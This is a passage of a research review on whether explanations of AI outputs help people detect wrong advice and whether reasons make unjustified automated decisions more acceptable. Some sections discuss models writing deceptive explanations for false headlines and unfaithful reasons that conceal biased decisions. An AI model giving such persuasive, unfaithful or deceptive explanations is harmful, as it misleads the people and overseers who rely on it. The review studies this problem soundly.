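The explanations themselves probably caused little of the drop in errors caught. When Mishra and colleagues averaged over the versions with and without separate verdicts, people given explanations followed right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) and overrode wrong advice only slightly less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing the separate verdicts had a larger effect on errors, as people overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, down from 41.9% (p = .040). The drop was largest when the two verdicts agreed, from 37.5% to 25.0%. People apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had made sure that the advice was no more likely to be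 right when the verdicts agreed.

Even the overall decline is uncertain, because a test across all four versions found no significant difference in how often people overrode wrong advice (p = .218). But people showed no sign of getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Mishra and colleagues suggest this is because the explanations described how the system reached its verdict but added no new evidence about the car.

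### Earlier experiments and pooled results

Studies from before 2025 had similar findings. Mishra and colleagues summarise two from 2021. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept right and wrong advice alike. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a model arrived at its prediction could become less likely to notice its large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case. Hunsicker and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on personnel selection by Cecil and colleagues, in which explanations did not offset the harm done by incorrect advice.

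*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) later pooled 33 such studies from 27 articles, all measuring how often people classified cases correctly. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received predictions without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, that effect would be about one percentage point.

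The true effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting, and found an effect of 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .06). Explanations that showed the influence of each feature had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactual explanations had an effect of −0.02, but the difference between types could be due to chance.

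Haag's analysis covers accuracy, not error detection. The review by Raees and Papangelis is more relevant because it includes only experiments that measured whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. It lists explanations that cite features or similar examples as having no effect on this ability. The methods that helped include second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the advice.

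### Experiments in which explanations helped

Hunsicker and colleagues cite Wang and Yin (2022) among the studies in which explanations helped people detect wrong outputs. They modelled their own bar charts on Wang and Yin's, so the chart format is unlikely to account for the different results. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations showing the importance of each feature helped people adopt more correct advice without making them override wrong advice less often, which is a benefit but not an improvement in error detection.

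Some of the most encouraging results come from medicine. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists assessed skin lesions with an AI system's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas they identified and the share of other lesions they correctly ruled out, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). Individually, 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the system's mistakes or followed more of its correct predictions.

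A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and no significant change in accuracy in four. It also reports more trust or confidence among clinicians in 24 of 33 assessments. Many of these studies compared doctors' accuracy before and after they received help from an AI system, so they measured the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation. Haag's results suggest that the prediction usually accounts for most of that effect. One study in the review, for instance, reports a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, but the AI system provided predictions as well as explanations.

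Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested explanations that warned people about bias. They asked 48 people in the United States to decide whether to release prisoners on parole. The researchers took criminal histories from court data and gave each history to Black and white candidates, and to men and women, so that neither race nor sex predicted who would reoffend. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations and a chart, in varying order. The recommendations were right half the time. The chart supposedly showed how biased the system was against an ethnic group and which features contributed, but the researchers generated the charts with random numbers.

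Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates. On average, this gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with recommendations and charts. The gap between male and female candidates shrank similarly. The researchers concluded that the charts had made decisions fairer.

But participants made only 8 decisions alone, compared with 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and fewer decisions produce larger gaps by chance. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time, as these participants were, would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The observed gaps were close to these, so the fact that they shrank is poor evidence of fairer decisions, although Daish and colleagues had run a simulation beforehand and judged that the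 unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results.

The charts did not make people much more sceptical of the system either. Participants agreed with 58.9% of its recommendations without charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .305), and their overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Because exactly half of the recommendations were right, we can calculate from these averages that participants rejected about 51% of the wrong recommendations without charts and 53% with them. A larger improvement would have been surprising, since the charts were random and could not help anyone identify the wrong recommendations. An accurate warning about bias might do better, but this experiment did not test one.

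### Why the results differ

Expertise is one possible reason, because experts have a better idea of what the correct answer should look like. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. The gains among dermatologists also fit this idea. However, about 40% of the participants in the job-applicant experiment said they had experience of selecting applicants, and the results held when Hunsicker and colleagues took this into account. They add that in most studies they know of, experts also struggled to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones. Expertise may help people spot errors without making explanations more useful for spotting them.

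An overseer also needs information to check an explanation against. A loan officer without the applicant's payslips, for instance, cannot spot a mistyped income. But having the information is not enough. Participants in the job-applicant experiment had the CV on the same page as the score, and the car buyers had the photographs and specifications. They still had to make the comparison, which takes more effort than accepting the advice.

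How easily someone can make that comparison depends on the kind of error. Nourani and colleagues' classifier seemed to rely on trees to identify a dog, which was an obviously bad reason. The charts of the job applicants showed sensible criteria, such as grades and English skills, and a participant had to consult the CV to find that the system had misjudged them. The explanations of car prices could be even harder to fault, because an explanation could describe a car's mileage and equipment accurately and still support the wrong verdict. The reader would need to know what such a car was worth. Nobody appears to have compared these kinds of error within a single task, so this account is a guess. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes more generally that the value of AI support depends on the task, and Haag thinks that the same type of explanation may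 help with one task and hinder another.

Experiments also differ in whether they tell participants the correct answer after each case. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The new analysis separated the experiments that gave this feedback from those that did not.

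When participants received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together performed clearly worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When participants received both, the pair performed 0.30 standard deviations better, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no detectable difference in experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the system is.

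This would explain the used-car results, because participants in that experiment never learned which of their decisions were correct. But the evidence is indirect, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of those assigned some participants to receive it and others to go without. Researchers may have offered feedback mainly in tasks that were easier to learn, in which case the tasks, rather than the feedback, could explain the better results.

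If feedback does matter, many overseers will find it hard to benefit from explanations. A dermatologist can often learn from a biopsy whether a lesion was a melanoma, but a recruiter who rejects a good applicant because of a wrong score will probably never find out how the applicant would have done in the job.

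## Are explanations written by language models convincing when they are wrong?

A large language model can write a fluent, specific reason for any verdict or its opposite, whereas a local explanation such as a bar chart can convey only a few facts in a fixed format. To prepare the experiment in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, news headlines and had it complete two sentences about each, one beginning "This is TRUE because" and the other "This is FALSE because". One headline falsely reported that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In support of the headline, GPT-3 described a nationwide bus tour, giving the campaign's name and a stop in Raleigh.

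A bank could obtain reasons for a refused loan in the same way, whether or not they had played any part in the decision.

### Does the stated reason match the real one?

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's explanation can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that did not. In the paper's example, a model compares two candidates for a nursing job, a compassionate and highly intelligent man of 54 and a woman of 26 who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. The model favours the woman by 74% to 26%. An explanation that cited only her skills, including problem-solving, could sound sensible. It would still be incomplete if her age or sex influenced the answer, and unsound if her problem-solving did not.

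Language models have no special insight into their own answers. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model writes its explanation by the same process it uses to produce an answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer.

Language models' explanations are still informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had other models predict how a model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations made the predictions more accurate for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. This is evidence of some faithfulness, but most of the wrong predictions remained. The researchers found no consistent link between size and faithfulness among commercial models.

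Many readers assume that the reason a language model gives for its answer is the real one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses reflected, at least somewhat faithfully, how it had reached its answers, in some cases because it had set out the steps or cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

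### Wrong verdicts with and without reasons

In an early experiment, *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would believe an AI system about health. 300 people in the United States rated ten statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), then saw the verdict of a supposed AI fact-checker and could change their ratings. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also read an implausible reason, which might be vague or discuss cats when the statement was about people. A third group saw the verdict and a plausible reason written by ChatGPT.

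For the five statements with wrong verdicts, on average 55% of people moved towards the verdict when they saw no reason, 59% when they saw an implausible reason and 72% when they saw a plausible one. For the five with correct verdicts, the figures were 60%, 61% and 66%. Plausible reasons therefore increased the share more for wrong verdicts than for correct ones, but the two sets contained different statements, and people who already agreed with a correct verdict could not move as far towards it.

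*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 people, 16 in each of five groups, judged claims that were hard to check. People who read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for those who had no help. But when ChatGPT was wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those without help. The experiment did not measure the effect of the verdict alone, so the explanations may have caused this drop, or people may simply have followed the verdict.

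Danry and colleagues compared verdicts with and without explanations. Their 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. Of these participants, 289 saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other 300 saw a label and an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive: it labeled a true headline false or a false one true. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reported 1,192 participants because that total included people who judged trivia instead of headlines.

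Labels that gave the wrong verdict on a headline misled people, and adding deceptive explanations misled them further. Danry and colleagues estimated that the deceptive labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points (p = .009) and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 (p = .0001).

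The study's better-known finding is that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, with a difference of 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not registered this analysis in advance. They suggest that the difference may arise because falsehoods are more novel or emotional, but it could also arise if people's first guesses were mostly right. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. The result therefore does not show that a language model's explanations are more persuasive when they support falsehoods than when they support truths.

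Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true without the verdict being true. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = .02), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines (p = .13). The study used only 28 headlines, about half of them false, so the first result may depend on about seven explanations of each kind.

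When given deceptive explanations, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more than others did. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made some of them feel better informed.

The models in these experiments are now several years old, but studies from 2026 show a similar pattern. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found that people accepted more of a model's answers, right or wrong, when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Of the formats tested, only a pair of arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

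Si and colleagues had tried a similar format, showing people arguments for both sides of a claim. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's usual explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time, so for every 100 claims people would avoid about five mistakes and make about 11 new ones.

### Sources and evidence

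After watching people use ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment that varied explanations and sources separately. They had 308 adults in the United States each answer eight factual questions with help from "Theta", supposedly a prototype language model. Theta answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly.

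| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers rejected | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations mostly made people more likely to follow an answer, whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations made people follow about nine percentage points more of the right answers and seven points more of the wrong ones, averaged over answers with and without sources. Sources without explanations made people follow six points more of the right answers and ten points fewer of the wrong ones.

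Participants could not tell from an explanation whether the answer was right. On a seven-point scale of how well Theta had justified its answers, they gave 5.52 to right answers with explanations and 5.51 to wrong answers with explanations. Explanations also reduced how often they wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% of the time when it came with neither an explanation nor sources to 28% when it came with an explanation.

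People clicked on at least one source link in 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, but the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Kim and colleagues supplied real and mostly accurate sources, and they warn that irrelevant or fake ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

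Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which means about half live in Brazil. People followed the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Three questions are a small sample, but Si and colleagues also found that people who recognized that an explanation was wrong most often did so because it contradicted itself.

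*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers a possible reason why wrong explanations can be convincing. When people judged chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors, their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and those who agreed found fewer errors.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that opened on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage. Participants could either use the verdict or ask for more research.

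| What participants read | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdict | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have the evidence at hand. This is plausible, but they designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed an increase of seven points like the one Kim and colleagues found. People who declined a wrong verdict also may not have noticed that it was wrong, since they might just have wanted more information.

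The explanations reduced how much people read. More than four in five people opened every document when they saw only the repeated verdict, but fewer than three in five did so when they had an explanation. The explanations summarised the documents, so some people may have felt no need to open them. Skipping the documents saves time if the summary is accurate, but it also removes a way to catch errors in the summary.

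In one experiment, model-written explanations helped people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested people on questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Those who saw only an AI system's prediction overcame its wrong answers 27.5% of the time, while those who also read a language model's explanation did so 47.5% of the time. They also agreed with more of the right answers (89.2%, up from 62.5%). Explanations by human experts were less useful on both counts. An LSAT question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so readers may have been able to check each step of the argument against the text, whereas Theta's users could not check a population figure without opening a source.

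### Is it the reason, its length or its confidence?

A typical answer from a language model gives a reason, is about a paragraph long and sounds confident. Any of these features could make it persuasive, and most experiments vary more than one at a time.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separately varied the length of models' answers and the confidence expressed in them. They showed 179 people answers from three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each answer began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Some answers had no explanation and were about nine words long. Others included a short explanation, typically making 24 to 34 words in total, or a long one, making 64 to 115.

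Confident wording made people think the answer was more likely to be correct, whichever model had written it. Adding a short explanation also raised people's confidence in an answer, and a long one raised it more.

Long explanations did not help people judge which answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if the two conditions did not differ as if they did.

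In a separate experiment with 122 people and ordinary explanations, the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers were a better guide to correctness than the participants' judgments, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 compared with about 0.6. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases from the first experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases. Confident wording is therefore useful if it reflects the model's chance of being right, but it misleads readers when the model always sounds sure.

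Expressed confidence is the best isolated of the three features. The shortest answers differed only in their stated level of confidence, so only that could explain the difference in ratings.

The evidence on length is weaker, because the long explanations also contained more content. A reader may reasonably find three supporting facts more convincing than one. To isolate the effect of length, Steyvers and colleagues would have had to pad an explanation without adding to its argument, which they did not do.

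Danry's and Kim's teams measured the effect of having an explanation by comparing it with a bare verdict, but they could not separate the effect of the reason from that of the additional words. Sergeeva and colleagues came closer to separating them. Their implausible reasons also added words but persuaded hardly more people than the bare verdict, which suggests that additional text is not enough if the reason is visibly bad. None of these experiments included a placebic explanation of the same length and tone as a real one.

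### From factual questions to decisions about people

Most of these experiments asked people to check facts, and the results may not apply to decisions about loans or jobs. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues on students' grades is the closest to a decision about a person. People who saw only the AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions. This matches the results for headlines and trivia, although the participants were judging past students and their answers affected nobody.

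Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on AI systems that advise people on an organisation's behalf, such as a company's chatbot. They found few direct studies of how people respond to false information from such systems in real use, so they relied mainly on experiments with search, quizzes and simulated advice.

Like Theta's users, a recruiter who reads a model's reason for rejecting a stranger knows little about the case beyond what is on the screen. She could check the reason against the candidate's CV, but Warren's participants opened fewer documents once they had a written explanation, and a busy recruiter might likewise skip the CV. An applicant refused a loan could still reject a false statement about her own income or job, however fluent the letter, but she could not check a claim that people with her history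 often default.

Faithfulness also matters more in decisions about people than in factual questions. If someone wants to know how many South Americans live in Brazil, a sound argument for the right answer is enough, however the model arrived at it. But if a model rejects a male nurse because of his sex and then writes that the other candidate solves problems better, the employer could compare the two CVs, find the statement true and never discover the discrimination. A formal audit may miss it too. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems based on language models, checked whether the systems' assessments were consistent with candidates' CVs, but notes that this check cannot show whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation.

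## Do people accept unjustified decisions about themselves more readily when given reasons?

Two experiments suggest that people can be receptive to baseless assessments of themselves, even when nobody gives them a reason. This is surprising because someone like a refused loan applicant knows her own circumstances better than any overseer does, so she should be hard to convince of something false about herself. But she usually sees only her own case, and she may never learn whether the refusal was right.

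### Random readings and wrong scores

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, built a webpage called the E-meter. Visitors wrote about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally, while a gauge on the page moved as they typed. A caption said that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was, but gave no reason for any of the gauge's readings. The gauge actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters, with a slight bias that made it drift in one direction over time.

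The 12 participants gave the E-meter a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many called it accurate as inaccurate. Many tested it by typing particular words and watching the gauge. When its reading differed from their own view, some made excuses for it, such as "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as though it could detect their real feelings behind their words.

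Twelve people are too few for a reliable figure, and the researchers revised the page after each of the first four participants to fix flaws that had come up. Luck may also explain part of the result. If the gauge was equally likely to drift either way, it would have ended on the correct side about half the time. A person who wrote a happy story and saw a positive reading had good reason to call it accurate. The excuses are better evidence because they came from people who had noticed a mismatch.

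If people accept random readings even when given no reason, a high acceptance rate among people given one shows little about the reason's effect.

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) tested whether a wrong score can change how people behave. Their 566 participants played borrowers in a game for real money. An investor with 10 units could keep them or give them to the borrower, which tripled them to 30. The borrower then chose how much of the 30 to return, with no penalty for keeping everything.

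One group of borrowers played without any prediction. The other four groups learned that their answers to an earlier questionnaire had been used to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. The prediction came from a machine-learning model in two groups and from human experts in the other two. In only one group of each pair did the investor supposedly know the prediction. Borrowers whose prediction came from the model learned roughly how it worked but received no reason for their own prediction.

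| Source of the prediction | Did the investor know it? | Average repayment if predicted to return more than 10 | Average repayment if predicted to return 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Model | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Borrowers without a prediction returned 12.15 units on average. When the investor knew the model's prediction, a favourable one raised repayments by 11% from that average and an unfavourable one lowered them by 25%.

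Wrong predictions accounted for most of this change. Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours to sort borrowers into generous and selfish types. Generous borrowers with an unfavourable prediction returned 31% less than generous borrowers with no prediction (9.49 units versus 13.73). Selfish borrowers with a favourable prediction returned 32% more than selfish borrowers with no prediction (12.46 versus 9.41), although this cost them money. Predictions that matched a borrower's type made no significant difference.

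Bauer and Gill attribute much of the effect to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen. On this account, a borrower starts from the prediction when working out what others expect of her and adjusts too little from there. Borrowers' guesses about how much the investor expected did shift in the same direction as their repayments. Similar shifts occurred when the investor did not know the prediction. They also occurred when the prediction came from human experts, so the effect did not depend on a computer. The additional drop to 9.13 units may have occurred because borrowers had an excuse to repay less: they could tell themselves that an investor who had seen an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway did not expect much back.

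The experiment has weaknesses. The survey question used to decide which predictions were "wrong" correctly classified only 63% of the borrowers who played without a prediction. Borrowers also stated what they would repay under each possible prediction before learning which one applied to them, and considering the two together may have encouraged them to give different answers. The cleanest test of anchoring is the case where the investor did not know the model's prediction. In that case, the shifts among all borrowers fell just short of statistical significance, although the shifts after wrong predictions were significant.

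The borrowers behaved this way even though they thought, on average, that the model was right only about 63% of the time. A new employee who learns that a system predicts she will perform poorly might likewise doubt the prediction and still put in less effort. Her record would then match the prediction, and the original error would be harder to find.

### Refusals with more or less explanation

Neither experiment varied the reasons people received. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) varied them in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, using fictional cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, or had frozen a bank account. They compared four types of explanation, two of which were the local and counterfactual kinds. The third described a similar past customer. For example, a driver called Sarah was told about Claire, who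 had a similar driving record and later had an accident. The fourth gave statistics for people in the same demographic groups.

In one online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases, either with one of four types of explanation throughout or with none. The type made little difference to whether people thought the process was fair or the person deserved the outcome. In a second experiment, 65 people saw all four types applied to the same person, and their ratings differed clearly by type. They rated decisions lower when the explanation relied on a similar customer, especially compared with the counterfactual explanation.

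The first experiment is closer to the situation of a real applicant, who has no other explanation to compare with hers. She may therefore not criticise a weak reason because she sees it alone. However, Binns and colleagues report tests that compare the four types of explanation with one another, not with the group that had no explanation, so the tests do not show whether reasons made the refusals more acceptable.

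Some remarks in interviews with 19 other people suggest how a counterfactual explanation might make a decision easier to accept. In one case, a bank refused a man a loan and explained that he would have got it with a higher income or a smaller request. A participant approved: "reject him, but give him alternatives". The participant judged the refusal by the alternatives it offered, which are a reason to like the explanation but not evidence that the bank had assessed the man correctly. In the larger online experiment, people who felt they understood a decision also tended to think that its subject deserved the outcome (a correlation of .36). The researchers had not expected this link, and either judgement could have led to the other.

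They had also planned to include cases in which a computer removed airline passengers from an overbooked flight. They dropped these cases from the online experiments because nearly all the interviewees found them very unfair. This made sense for comparing types of explanation, but these cases could best have shown whether giving a reason makes an apparently unfair decision more acceptable.

In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) compared different amounts of explanation. They took 480 real loan applications, trained a model on 70% of them and had it decide the rest. They then told 397 people about two of the applicants it had refused. One group learned only that the company had refused the loan. A second group also saw the factors the model had used and the applicant's details. A third also saw the factors ranked by importance, and a fourth saw all of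 this plus three counterfactual explanations.

| What participants saw | Felt adequately informed (1–5) | Trusted the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Factors | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Factors and their ranking | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Factors, ranking and counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

Trust was about half a standard deviation higher in the last group than in the first. The first group is an imperfect baseline because its members, unlike the others, did not learn that the decision was automated. But trust was also significantly higher in the fourth group than in the second, and both of those groups knew the decision was automated.

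Greater trust might be reasonable if the extra information showed that the model was sound. But the list of factors included the applicant's gender, which US lenders may not lawfully hold against an applicant. Gender ranked last, and at least one participant objected to it, but people who saw the list trusted the system no less, on average, than people who saw only the refusal. Schoeffer and colleagues did not set out to test this. They deliberately left open whether the system was fair, and asked only whether people felt informed enough to judge its fairness and whether they trusted it.

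The questions about information and trust also measure different things. In an earlier pilot, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), one statement put to participants was that they had learned enough to tell whether the procedures were fair. Someone who has discovered that a lender penalises women could strongly agree with that statement without trusting the system. In the later experiment, however, people who felt better informed tended to trust the system much more.

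Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, criticise research that treats favourable opinions of a system as the goal of explanations, because such research assumes that the system deserves them. Schöffer (2023), in *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, warns that designers could use explanations to make vulnerable people trust problematic systems.

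*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* describes an experiment with five types of explanation, one of them based on audit results. The explanations generally helped people understand the decisions, but their fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the type of explanation.

### Reasons that do not address the complaint

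In *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025), the decision process had an obvious fault. The researchers asked 921 people in Austria to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, having a bad experience that included overly personal interview questions, and then receiving a rejection email. Half imagined that an AI system had interviewed them, and half imagined a human recruiter. In each half, some people were given no reason for the rejection, while others read that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had also worked in senior management and in the industry.

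This reason did not mention the interview questions, but it made the process seem fairer. With the AI interviewer, average ratings of the process rose from 1.70 to 2.10 on a five-point scale, and ratings of the outcome rose from 1.86 to 2.18. With the human recruiter, ratings of the process rose from 2.12 to 2.32, while ratings of the outcome barely changed (2.18 to 2.23). The reason improved opinions of the outcome significantly more after an AI interview than after a human one, perhaps because opinions started lower with the AI.

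All these averages are well below the midpoint of 3, so the reason made people less dissatisfied, but they were still dissatisfied on average. They may also have learned something useful about the process from it. If the company chose candidates for their experience, the intrusive questions might not have affected the result. The rejection may also have been correct, since nothing in the story suggested that the applicant was better than the people who progressed. Malin and colleagues therefore showed that a reason can reduce people's dissatisfaction even when it does not address their complaint, but they did not show that it can make people accept a wrong decision.

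Organisations could make their decisions more acceptable by explaining them long before they used AI. According to a review by Bobocel and Zdaniuk, since the early 1980s researchers have studied how explanations affect perceptions of fairness at work. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled 54 independent samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people judged a decision to be and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more when the outcome was unfavourable. They also helped more as excuses, in which the decider denies full responsibility, than as justifications, in which the decider accepts responsibility but defends the decision.

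A company that rejects an applicant is offering an excuse if it blames a hiring freeze and a justification if it praises the successful candidate. Applicants can rarely check whether there was a freeze. A bank that blames its computer might benefit in the same way, but this is a guess because the meta-analysis covered explanations from human organisations.

Some of the pooled effects concern how adequate people found an explanation, not just whether they received one. These are harder to interpret, because people who already feel well treated may judge the reasons they hear more generously. The quality of an explanation can also matter. *Explanations*, a study of customers whom a business had let down, found that apologies and excuses satisfied them more than justifications did, but only when the explanation seemed good.

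The clearest test in which people knew they had been wronged did not involve a computer. *The Effects of Explanations on Negative Reactions to Deceit* (Shapiro, 1991) studied people who had learned that someone had deceived them. Explanations reduced their disapproval, their sense of injustice and their wish to punish the deceiver. The size of the reduction depended on the type of explanation, how badly the deception had affected them, and how adequate and honest the explanation seemed. An explanation could therefore make people more forgiving without persuading them that nothing wrong had happened.

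### Few experiments use decisions known to be wrong

The main experiments don't answer this question directly. A direct test would have to give people decisions about themselves, make some of those decisions wrong or unfair, and vary the reasons given, and each experiment lacks at least one of these features.

| Experiment | Who was the subject? | Did the reasons vary? | Was there a known error or wrong? |
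|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | The participant | No | Yes, the readings were random |
| Bauer and Gill | The participant | No | Yes, judged by one survey question |
| Binns and colleagues | A fictional person | Yes | No |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Another applicant | Yes | Not tested |
| Malin and colleagues | The participant, in an imagined role | Yes | A bad interview, but not a wrong decision |
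| Shapiro | The participant | Yes | Yes, but a deception, not an automated decision |

In an experiment on peer grading, students received grades for their own work, but the study compared expected grades with unexpected ones rather than correct grades with incorrect ones.

Telling people about an injustice does not always change their opinions much. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants who read that hiring decisions are unjust towards marginalised groups rated the process as slightly less fair than other participants did. The difference accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings, and the groups' other fairness ratings did not differ. A similar statement about bail decisions lowered three kinds of fairness rating, but accounted for no more than 4% of the variation in any of them. Participants already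 considered both areas unfair on average, so many may have learned nothing new from the statements. The statements also described decisions in general, not the individual decision that a refused applicant needs to know about.

### Accepting, believing and not challenging

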